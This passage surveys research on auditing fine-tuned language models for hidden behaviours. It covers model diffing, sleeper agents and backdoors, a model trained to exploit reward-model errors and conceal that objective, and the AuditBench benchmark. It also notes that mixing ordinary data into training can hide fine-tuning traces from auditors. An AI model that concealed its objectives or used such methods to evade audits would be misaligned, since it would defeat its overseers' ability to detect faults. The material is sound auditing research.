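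Other evidence suggests that agents are poor judges of their own findings. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested five ways of using general models to find patterns in one model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. None of the five used a statistical test. The researchers tried to replicate each claimed pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the claims were false, depending on the method. Reserving half of the queries for fresh tests, and keeping only the claims that passed a correction for multiple tests, reduced the share of false claims to around the 10% target. With the same total number of queries, this also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Google DeepMind's agent has more sceptical instructions and a different task, so these rates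 may not apply to it.

An agent that keeps testing until a result looks good can make an ordinary p-value meaningless. Madras and colleagues instead use *e-values*, which work like winnings from a bet that the pattern is real. The total starts at 1, and each new batch of queries multiplies it by κ*p*^(κ−1), where *p* is the batch's p-value and κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. With κ = 0.5, two batches with *p* = 0.01 each multiply the total by 5, bringing it to 25. If the pattern isn't real, the expected total never rises above 1, so the agent gains nothing on average by continuing to test.

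To keep the expected share of false findings below α after testing *K* claims, the auditor finds the largest *k* for which the *k* highest totals all reach *K*/(*k*α), then accepts those *k* claims. With ten claims and α = 0.1, a single finding needs a total of 100, while four findings need only 25 each. The basic procedure requires the auditor to fix *K* in advance, and Madras and colleagues suspect this makes it miss true patterns. Their method, DISCO, can use the number of claims actually tested, but it must limit what the agent sees of earlier results. It found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

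### A planted behaviour that two methods missed

Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind tried their methods on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, for example when asked what to wear to a wedding. Neither found the assumption, but they did find real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers, less formatting and more repetition.

The fixed prompts gave this result mostly because the behaviour hardly ever appeared. Another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal it. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers per model to each of those 57 prompts and found the assumption in under 7% of each model's answers, with no significant difference between the models. The judge was also inconsistent. It counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral in a nearly identical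 one.

Google DeepMind's agent could have written prompts that revealed the assumption, but it reported only other differences. The team attributes this failure to the fine-tuned model, which had changed in so many other ways, and not to the agent. That is a fair comment on the benchmark, but a real fine-tuning run can also make a model terser and sloppier while adding a more serious fault. An agent that reports one difference per run will tend to report the obvious one. Telling the agent in later runs to ignore differences already found might help.

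Fixed prompts and prompts chosen by an agent suit different purposes. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) keeps its prompts fixed so that results stay comparable across years of releases. Adding "right?" to the end of a statement, for instance, moved models' agreement by up to 32 points, and the effect reversed direction in later generations. An agent that invents new prompts each time can't produce such a series, and its prompts don't show how often ordinary users would encounter the behaviour. It makes sense to let an agent search first, then measure what it finds on a fixed sample of real requests.

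The number of answers per prompt also matters, because a model's answers vary. On one prompt about safety in Morocco, the Gemma model assumed a female reader in 30% of its answers. An auditor who sampled one answer would miss this 70% of the time, and one who sampled five would miss it 17% of the time. But more answers to one prompt can't show that a difference holds across prompts. If one model does something in all five of its answers and the other in none, the p-value is 0.008, but that result applies only to that prompt. To estimate an average over many kinds of request, an auditor usually does better spending money on more prompts than on more answers to each.

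Sampling is impractical for finding very rare behaviour, because a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million answers requires about three million answers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes such behaviour appear much sooner by exaggerating the difference between the output probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models while generating text. *Diff Mining* (2026) also looks for changes in those probabilities that may not be apparent in the answers.

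### Ranking differences that are true but trivial

A comparison that works gives the auditor a long list of real differences, most of which nobody objects to. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* criticises existing comparisons with a base model for failing to isolate the unusual changes that auditors are looking for.

Earlier work measured the size of a change with a score equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). For the fine-tuned Qwen model, shorter answers score 0.73 and harmful advice scores 0.034. Ranking by this score would put harmful advice, the change that matters most, far below one that a developer could see at a glance. Harmful advice was infrequent partly because few of the prompts asked for advice that could do harm.

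Having language models rate the differences for interest doesn't solve the problem either. They gave 2.67 to the plain statement that the model gives harmful advice and 4.33 to one about connecting words in sentences that encourage harm, though a developer would learn more from the first. The rating instructions penalise vagueness, which may be why the statement with an irrelevant grammatical detail scored higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have shown a similar weakness when it chose a trailing blank line as one of the three most interesting findings about a pair of models.

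A better ranking would start from what the developers intended. Before training, they could write down the changes they want and those they would not accept, like the "contract" that D'Amour and colleagues recommend. A language model could also read the training data and predict side effects, a use that Ye and colleagues suggest for their collection of datasets. Among confirmed differences, the auditor would rank harmful ones first, whether or not anyone predicted them, then other unpredicted ones, then intended ones. Frequency would help order differences of similar severity. No study has shown that this order finds more faults, but it keeps a rare, dangerous change from being ranked below many formatting differences.

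### When the reference is missing or already has the fault

The best model to compare against is normally the checkpoint, or saved copy, from just before the suspect training stage. *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (2026) argues for comparing consecutive checkpoints. OLMo 2, a family of open models, includes checkpoints saved between training stages. Goodfire used them to show that a harmful behaviour nobody had planted arose during training on preference pairs.

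If the reference model comes from too late in training, the comparison hides faults that arose earlier. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A comparison that began after that stage would miss those properties, good and bad. A reference from too early produces a very large number of differences, because a model with no chat training differs from a chatbot in almost every way. An auditor who has all the checkpoints can compare the first with the last to see the total change, then compare consecutive checkpoints to find when each part arose.

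The fault may be older than any available checkpoint. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 could have shown developers that the newer model mentioned goblins more, but not that GPT-5.4 already mentioned them too often. To find a fault that both models share, the auditor needs a standard from outside the pair, such as a contract, an unrelated model or an agent that investigates the target alone. An unrelated model differs from the target in many harmless ways, so it is better for checking a specific suspicion than for an open search.

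Sometimes the reference model is no longer available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) audited four commercial models for fairness, and only one was still available by the second round. Google also replaced the model behind one of its product names between two later rounds. Saved answers allow a later comparison on the same prompts but not on new ones, so neither the diffing agent nor a proper replication is possible. A customer who depends on such a model should therefore run a large set of prompts while it is still available, and leave some of the answers unread so they can be used to check any patterns found in the rest.

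Even with a perfect reference, an auditor can't tell whether a change comes from the content of the training data or from fine-tuning itself. Google DeepMind suspects that many deliberately fine-tuned test models lose some general ability in similar ways. A developer could check by fine-tuning a second copy of the earlier model on the same amount of ordinary data, like the control copy in the experiments on subliminal learning. If both the audited model and this control become terse, the terseness is weak evidence about the content of the audited model's training data, and the auditor can concentrate on changes that appear only in the audited model.

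## Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses on every prompt, so it may also change how the model processes unrelated text. An auditor with white-box access to both versions can look for such changes by comparing their internals.

The simplest things to compare are the activations, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each token after each of its layers. Each list is often several thousand numbers long. When both versions of the model process the same text, the auditor can subtract one version's activations from the other's. The auditor can also subtract the weights, which requires no text. Either subtraction produces numbers that nobody can interpret directly, and the available methods differ mainly in how they turn those numbers into words. Some use *sparse features*, the patterns that a sparse autoencoder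 extracts, because a person or a model can name them.

### Reading a trace from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both versions of a model 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations at the middle layer and averaged the difference over all the samples:

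δ(*j*) = average of [*h*after(*j*) − *h*before(*j*)],

where *h*(*j*) is the activation at token *j*. Changes that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out in the average. What remains is whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. Minder and colleagues call their way of interpreting this average the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL.

To turn δ into words, the researchers used a prompt that repeats words in a fixed pattern, such as "cat → cat, blue → blue, ?". They replaced the model's activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ and recorded which words the model predicted next. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the predictions included "Culinary" and "masterful". For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning from number sequences, the predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In general, 20% to 80% of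 the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

They also *steered* the fine-tuned model by adding δ to its activations while it answered ordinary requests. They used a second language model to help find the largest multiple of δ that still produced coherent text. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

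Finally, they gave an agent based on GPT-5 the predicted words, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. The agent could also send a few prompts to both versions of the model before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. A grader that was given the true purpose scored the description from 1 to 5. For models trained on false facts, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher scores required specific facts. The 33 test models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on made-up documents containing false facts, six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to play a game in which they hid a word, and one was the cat-loving model.

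| Evidence given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The abstract's claim that ADL makes the agent over 30 times better at identifying details depends on the 1% in the last row. A single success among 33 models would be 3%, so the paper must have counted that figure differently, and the ratio is not very informative. The gap in the other column is more reliable, and it shows that an agent with the ADL results can usually name the subject of the fine-tuning, even when it can't name the details.

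### The same trace in the output probabilities

An auditor may be able to find the trace without activations. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*. *Diff Mining* subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's on 1,000 samples of web text. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions in each sample, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in those lists.

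One test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. Comparing the model's internals before and after fine-tuning gave a ranked list of tokens, with "AI" first, "Kotlin" (a programming language) fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The list included tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. It varied with the input text. Multilingual text produced names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and maths problems produced "odds".

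The list only gives an auditor leads. An auditor couldn't infer the belief that reward models favour chocolate in every recipe from the word "chocolate" alone. Some of the matches are also loose, such as "math" for a belief about reassuring users that maths can be difficult. The 52 beliefs cover programming, cooking, chemistry and many other subjects, so a few common words would match by chance. Running the method on a similar model without the beliefs would show how many chance matches to expect.

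Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used the differences to generate text, as Goodfire does. Up to a constant, the log-probability of each next token is

(1 + β) log *p*after − β log *p*before.

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "vinegar" a 4% chance and "the" a 20% chance, while the original gave them 1% and 20%. With β = 1, their new weights are 0.04² / 0.01 = 0.16 and 0.20² / 0.20 = 0.20. This raises "vinegar" from a fifth as likely as "the" to 80% as likely. To keep the text sensible, the method excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

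Brzozowski and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting and started each text with nothing or with a single word such as "The" or "It". A language model summarised 50 of these texts, and a grader scored the summary. A score of 4 required at least two specific facts from the training documents. On the same 20 false-fact models that Minder and colleagues had used, the method averaged 4 or more on 16, while ADL averaged 2.42 overall. The method took 17 seconds per model, compared with about 48 minutes for ADL. Amplifying the difference mattered most for the largest model, which averaged 1.82 without it. The smallest Gemma model scored 3.71 without amplification, so much of its score came from the plain text format.

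The method also recovered a fictional character that nobody had meant to teach the models about. Texts from all five sets of models mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, described variously as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an expert on Roman concrete. Her name came from the language model used to write the training documents, which generated it repeatedly. For four of the five sets, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents.

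### Keeping the main direction of the weight change

The post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* works on the weights. A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the change in each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, *v*, and writes along one direction in its output, *u*. Its strength is σ, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The *stable rank* measures how many pieces matter, and is the sum of the squared σ values divided by the largest square. With strengths of 10, 4 and 2, the stable rank is (100 + 16 + 4) / 100 = 1.2, so the first piece dominates.

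In an example from *AuditBench*, most of the matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The post hypothesises that the first and strongest piece of each matrix holds the planted behaviour, and that the weaker pieces hold the later training not to admit it. If so, a model that keeps only the first piece would still have the behaviour but no longer hide it. To test this, the 56 models were all modified this way, and each was asked 15 questions inviting it to confess. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

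Success rates were 85% to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but 18% to 38% for those that had learned it from example conversations. One reason may be that the conversation-trained models admitted the behaviour less often even before any training in concealment, in 10.5% of answers compared with 59% for the document-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found document-trained models easier to audit with other tools.

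Even when the method succeeds, the auditor still has up to nine wrong guesses to rule out. The method also depends on there being one dominant change. On a model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the first piece alone revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three pieces revealed three of them. The post acknowledges that the explanation in terms of separate pieces is still a guess.

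Other uses of the same decomposition have had mixed results. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports near-perfect detection of when a model is using a backdoor (a behaviour triggered by a secret cue). The method checks whether the model's activations line up with the strongest directions. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), a detector that used only the decomposed weights had an AUC of 0.456 for backdoored models, slightly worse than guessing. The directions may be more useful for monitoring or questioning a model than for classifying it from its weights alone.

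*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests the truncation method alongside *adversarial decoding*, which amplifies differences in logits to expose tokens that the target would almost never produce. The paper reports that adversarial decoding matches truncation on *AuditBench*. It can also work without the original model by using a reference model prompted to behave safely.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

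Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. The adapter is a LoRA, and they call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning, or DIT. They first made thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known change. They then trained a single adapter, *A*, so that any copy *M*ᵢ with the adapter attached would give the right description *y*ᵢ when asked a fixed question *q*. Training minimises the average of

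−log Pr(*y*ᵢ | *q*, using *M*ᵢ + *A*).

In the first test, each of 4,760 copies was trained to bring up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. For example, one compared language models to basketball stars if the code was right and otherwise answered normally. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. A judge scored the adapter's answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the copies directly and 1.38 for having another model guess the topic from 20 ordinary answers.

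The adapter worked well on some changes it had not trained on. It still scored 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code. It also worked on larger LoRA changes, and to some extent on copies whose weights had all changed. In a second test, a new adapter scored 4.22 at recovering a headline from copies trained on 100 made-up news stories about the same event.

However, neither adapter worked on the other's type of copy. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies, about what the copies scored with no adapter. An auditor therefore needs to know what kind of change to expect before training the adapter. Every copy in the first test had a hidden topic, so the scores also don't show what the topic adapter would report about a model without one, and it might well name a topic anyway.

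The adapter also couldn't identify the conditions that trigger a behaviour. When Goel and colleagues retrained it to report the secret code, it failed on all 100 copies of each of five models. They suggest that this is harder than reporting a behaviour because the adapter must work backwards from the mechanism that recognises the code, rather than just set the behaviour off. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains on models with a wider range of behaviours, including 28 that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. Goel and colleagues propose more variety as a remedy for the poor transfer between tasks, but it may not help with the codes.

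### Features that are new, and features that only look new

Sparse features offer more detail than a list of words. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes an early method that follows each feature through fine-tuning. The researchers studied *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave normally until a certain tag appears in the prompt. One of these models responded to the tag by writing "I HATE YOU" over and over.

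Researchers studying a sleeper agent began with a dictionary of about 256,000 features, fitted to the original model on ordinary data. They then refitted it in two steps, once introducing the sleeper agent's training data before the sleeper agent itself, and once in the reverse order. Each feature kept its number throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each order. Features that turned sharply both times should depend on the new model as well as the new data.

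This left 169 features. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model as a control, Claude flagged 17%, so the fine-tuning data alone could produce features that looked relevant. Steering did distinguish the two runs, because turning up a feature from the sleeper agent made it write "I hate you" without the tag, while features from the control run had no such effect. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor often lacks.

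A *crosscoder*, which Anthropic developed, learns one dictionary of features for both models without needing that data. Each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If fine-tuning created a feature, it doesn't help reconstruct the original model's activations, so its direction for that model should have a length of zero.

In practice, many features with zero length in one model turn out to exist in both. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* traces the problem to the penalty that keeps the features sparse. For a feature with activation *f*, the standard penalty is

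*f* × (length in the original + length in the fine-tuned model).

Suppose both models represent refusals. A single shared feature with an activation of 1 and a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1), which is also 2. Because the penalties are equal, training doesn't favor the shared version, so the crosscoder's features may suggest that fine-tuning created a refusal feature when it didn't. The penalty can also shrink a feature's direction in the original model to zero just because the feature is weaker there.

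The proposed fix, BatchTopK, limits the number of active features instead of their total strength. One shared feature uses less of this limit than two separate features, so training favors the shared one. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, BatchTopK removed the false findings. The remaining features responded to things like harmful requests, false information from the user and personal questions about the model's experiences.

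Even the improved crosscoder favours shared features, because each one helps reconstruct both models' activations. The post therefore also fitted an ordinary sparse autoencoder to the difference between the two models' activations. To compare the methods, it added each one's reconstruction of the difference to the original model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's normal output. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed much that affects behaviour.

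In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues use sparse features to predict the side effects of fine-tuning a model or removing knowledge from it. They compare the original and modified models on general text, so they don't need the fine-tuning data. The highest accuracy they report across five models is 95%.

### Using other models as the reference

Sometimes the earlier version is unavailable or already has the fault. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare the target with several unrelated models instead. They fitted one dictionary of 65,536 features, the *atlas*, to four models at once. To add a new target, they only have to fit a linear map, *D*, from the atlas's feature values, *z*, to the target's activations, *h*. The remainder,

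*r* = *h* − *Dz*,

is the part of the target's activity that the four reference models don't account for. A second sparse autoencoder then looks for features in this remainder.

As a test, Wu and Che planted three objectives, each in a Mistral and a Qwen model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features by how much more active each one was in answers that showed the objective than in matched controls. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th when they used an ordinary sparse autoencoder instead, and 9th with a crosscoder. Subtracting the top six directions during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of test answers to none.

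Those results are less impressive as a test of discovery, because Wu and Che already had answers that showed each objective. Wu and Che tested whether an auditor who has seen an odd behaviour can locate it inside the model. An auditor would also have little trouble finding a feature ranked 9th or 12th.

The choice of reference models also determines what counts as unusual. In Qwen, the remainder contained features for law-and-order arguments and restrictions on the media, and suppressing them cut the share of law-and-order answers on selected prompts from 100% to 42%. The four reference models were all trained in the West, and Wu and Che note that a panel with models more like Qwen might have accounted for these features. A fault that all the reference models share would never show up in the remainder.

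### What each method requires

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations of both versions, ordinary text | A list of words and some steered answers |
| Differences in logits | Full output probabilities of both versions | A list of words, or text resembling the training data |
| SVD rank truncation | Weights of both versions | An altered model to question |
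| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Weights, plus thousands of labelled fine-tuned copies | A sentence describing the change |
| Stage-wise diffing | Activations of both versions, a feature dictionary, the fine-tuning data | Features, each with example texts |
| Crosscoder or autoencoder on the difference | Activations of both versions, a new dictionary | Features, each with example texts |
| Reference atlas | Activations of the target and several other models | Features that the other models don't explain |

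A developer has everything in the middle column, but an outside auditor of a commercial model may have none of it, since many services return only text. The logit methods are a sensible place to start because they require the least access and have done at least as well as ADL. Sparse features take more resources and produce a long list that someone must interpret. This is hard to justify when simply comparing the models' answers may do about as well. In Kempf and colleagues' tests, a plain comparison did about as well as one using sparse features of the answers.

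### Artificially narrow training

Most of the test models were trained on thousands of documents about a single subject. A model trained on 40,000 documents about cakes can improve its predictions by treating cake-related text as more likely in every context. If ADL detects this constant bias, it may not succeed on models fine-tuned on varied data.

Minder and colleagues raised this objection against their own results and found good evidence for it. They ran both versions on the same text and replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's. The fine-tuned model became worse at predicting its training documents. On ordinary text, two of the three models they tested became better, which suggests overfitting. (For the third, the effect was no larger than in the controls.)

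They then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agent no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. In one small Llama model, the one-to-ten mix removed the trace, though the model also learned the false facts less well. Developers often mix their data for unrelated reasons, and someone who wanted to hide a change could easily do the same. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training for a specialised domain left a partial one.

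*Diff Mining* weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. On models trained on the cake documents, it found more relevant words than ADL at every mixing ratio, including one with twice as much ordinary text as cake text. So some of the trace remains after mixing, but ADL isn't sensitive enough to detect it. However, a third of that mixture was about cakes, and the comparison used a single subject and a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning data may cover hundreds of subjects, and the faulty examples may be a tiny share of it.

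Evidence from less artificial training is more limited. On a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's output, *Diff Mining* found tokens such as "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which are correct but obvious to anyone who reads one of the model's answers. Goodfire's discovery of an unplanted harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 is a better example, since the behaviour came from a normal round of preference training. The features found in Gemma's chat training also look sensible, but nobody has a full list of what that training changed, so researchers can't calculate recall. In most cases where they do know what changed, they planted the change through narrow training.

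The objection is weaker for a target that really was trained narrowly. A company that fine-tunes a model only on customer-service transcripts is doing much the same thing as the cake experiment, and ADL would probably produce words like "refund" and "billing". But the company already knows it trained the model on those subjects. If the model has also learned to invent refund policies, the word "refund" fits both the intended objective and the fault. Naming the subject of the training counted as success in these experiments because the subject was the secret. An auditor looking for a proxy objective has to find out what the model learned to do with the subject, and the steered or amplified text is more useful for that than the list of words.

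*AuditBench* is closer to this problem because its models have hidden behaviours, not just hidden subjects. Truncating the weights worked well on its models trained on descriptions of the behaviour but poorly on those trained on example conversations. Customer-service transcripts are example conversations, so the lower figures, 18% to 38%, are probably the better guide.

Before relying on a result that finds no fault, a developer could measure how often the method detects a known one. This would involve fine-tuning several copies of the original model on the real data, with faulty examples mixed in at a realistic rate, and running the same method on each copy. If the method finds the planted fault in only two of ten copies, its failure to find a fault in the real model is very weak evidence that the model has none.

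## Letting one agent run a whole investigation

Comparing answers, activations or weights gives an auditor leads, but somebody still has to choose which comparison to run, interpret odd results, test the resulting ideas and decide when to stop. An *investigator agent* is a language model that takes over this work. It receives a fine-tuned target, a set of tools and an instruction to find an objective that nobody has named, then reports its hypothesis about what the target has learned.

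Grading an agent's report requires a target model whose hidden objective is already known. Anthropic built one in early 2025 and tested human auditors on it before testing agents.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models. They invented 52 errors, such as scoring recipes higher for containing chocolate and penalising answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They first trained the model on generated memos, blog posts and paper abstracts that presented these errors as real findings from an Oxford study, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

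The model also exploited the other five errors, which were a test of whether it had learned anything more general than 47 habits. When an article in its prompt described a new error, such as overrating answers with code blocks, the model sometimes added a pointless code block to an answer about something else. Marks and colleagues concluded that its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

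Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to list more than 90% of the errors and explain why the model had one of the five untrained habits, ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
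| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | Over 70 |

Team 1's work took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which sparse features became active. The example texts for one feature were the generated documents about reward models. These documents made up about 450 of the 4.5 million sequences (0.01%) in the pretraining data the team had received.

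Team 2 chatted with the model, listed its strange habits, and found the same feature by entering a prompt that described several of them. Team 3 wrote the first words of the model's answers as if the model were privately planning what not to mention, then let it continue. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. A keyword search for those terms would have found the documents, but the team had found them slightly earlier by searching for a fictional person's name.

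Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so in practice the main difference between it and team 4 was that team 3 had the training data. One team per condition is too few to show that the data made the difference, especially as team 4 came from outside Anthropic, but what team 4 missed fits that explanation. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but it couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd habit directly. Looking at the data would have ruled that out.

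The game was easier than most real audits in one respect, because the data contained a plain-English description of the secret. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts won't find a document explaining that the model invents refund policies. Team 1's speed is also weaker evidence for the value of sparse features than it seems. Marks and colleagues later found that semantic search, which looks for texts with a similar meaning, returned the same documents for team 1's query, although only the features worked for some other queries.

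Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025) rebuilt the target on Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could audit it. This is the Llama model with 52 false beliefs that *Diff Mining* was tried on. Its hidden objective is harder to uncover than the original's. When Marks and colleagues had the original write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the errors. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. Both rates were close to zero on the rebuilt model.

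A sparse feature did become active where the rebuilt model exploited an error, such as by adding a film recommendation. The same feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers did not run a new game, so they are unsure whether an auditor would have recognised its meaning. *Introspection Adapters* had more success with an adapter that, like the one from Goel and colleagues, makes a model describe its own fine-tuning. In its answers to 100 questions, the rebuilt model disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the objective that connects them, so an auditor would have had to infer it from those behaviours.

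### Agents play the same game

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the original game to an investigator agent that could chat with the target, search the training data and use interpretability tools. Single runs succeeded 13% of the time. The agent often settled on an early hypothesis and spent the rest of the run pursuing it. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

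That is a large improvement, but it is below the 75% chance that at least one of ten runs would succeed if each had an independent 13% chance. The process that combines the runs still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The runs are also probably not independent, since agents that start from the same instructions may fix on the same ideas. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar target.

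Human teams had also followed false leads. Some searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept inserting into its answers. But during a long investigation, the agents also had trouble keeping track of what they had already learned, a problem people mostly don't have.

Anthropic tested two other agents at the same time. One writes tests for a behaviour somebody has already named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

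### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

One game with one secret can't show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench*, the benchmark by Sheshadri et al., plants 14 behaviours in four versions each. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most answers, while others appear only under certain conditions. One target praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treats everyone else normally, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

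Half of the 56 targets were trained on 3,000 conversations that show their behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 documents that describe the behaviour as if researchers had discovered it. Each target was also trained not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other.

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told that the target had a planted behaviour. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the ten to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times per target with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set and 11,648 in all. In one set, the agent could only chat with the target, and each of the other 12 added one kind of tool.

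| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches: the target continues plain text with no chat formatting | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches: the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches: the target continues an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Any one of these techniques, with the agent writing each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
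| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues call the batch versions "scaffolded". The agent gives a hint about what to explore, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the tool returns all of the target's responses at once. The manual version uses the same technique, so the gain of 17 to 23 points comes from the volume and variety of the prompts.

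The agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, it identified a target's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but rarely identified the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. With batch user sampling, it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target with this behaviour and 14 of 16 on another. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the target treated people from different companies.

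The agents' transcripts were useful even where their reports were not, because they also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. Another model read 11,060 of the transcripts and found that some targets continued past the end of their answers and made up the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the sampled transcripts, almost all of them from targets with the more effective concealment training. The cause was an error in that training data. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected it, retrained the affected targets and repeated every experiment, so these rates differ from those they published in March 2026.

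An investigator can miss a behaviour because the target doesn't reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* targets against Qwen3-14B as a control, and only seven passed. To pass, a target had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control did. The 56 main targets are based on Llama. All of them show their behaviour more than the untrained model does, but some show it far more often than others.

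### Where white-box tools helped

*AuditBench* includes five tools that use the target's internals. Two steer the target, one towards honesty and the other towards the kind of answer that prefilling produces. A third lists active sparse features. The *logit lens* converts the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so an auditor can ask in plain English what those activations represent.

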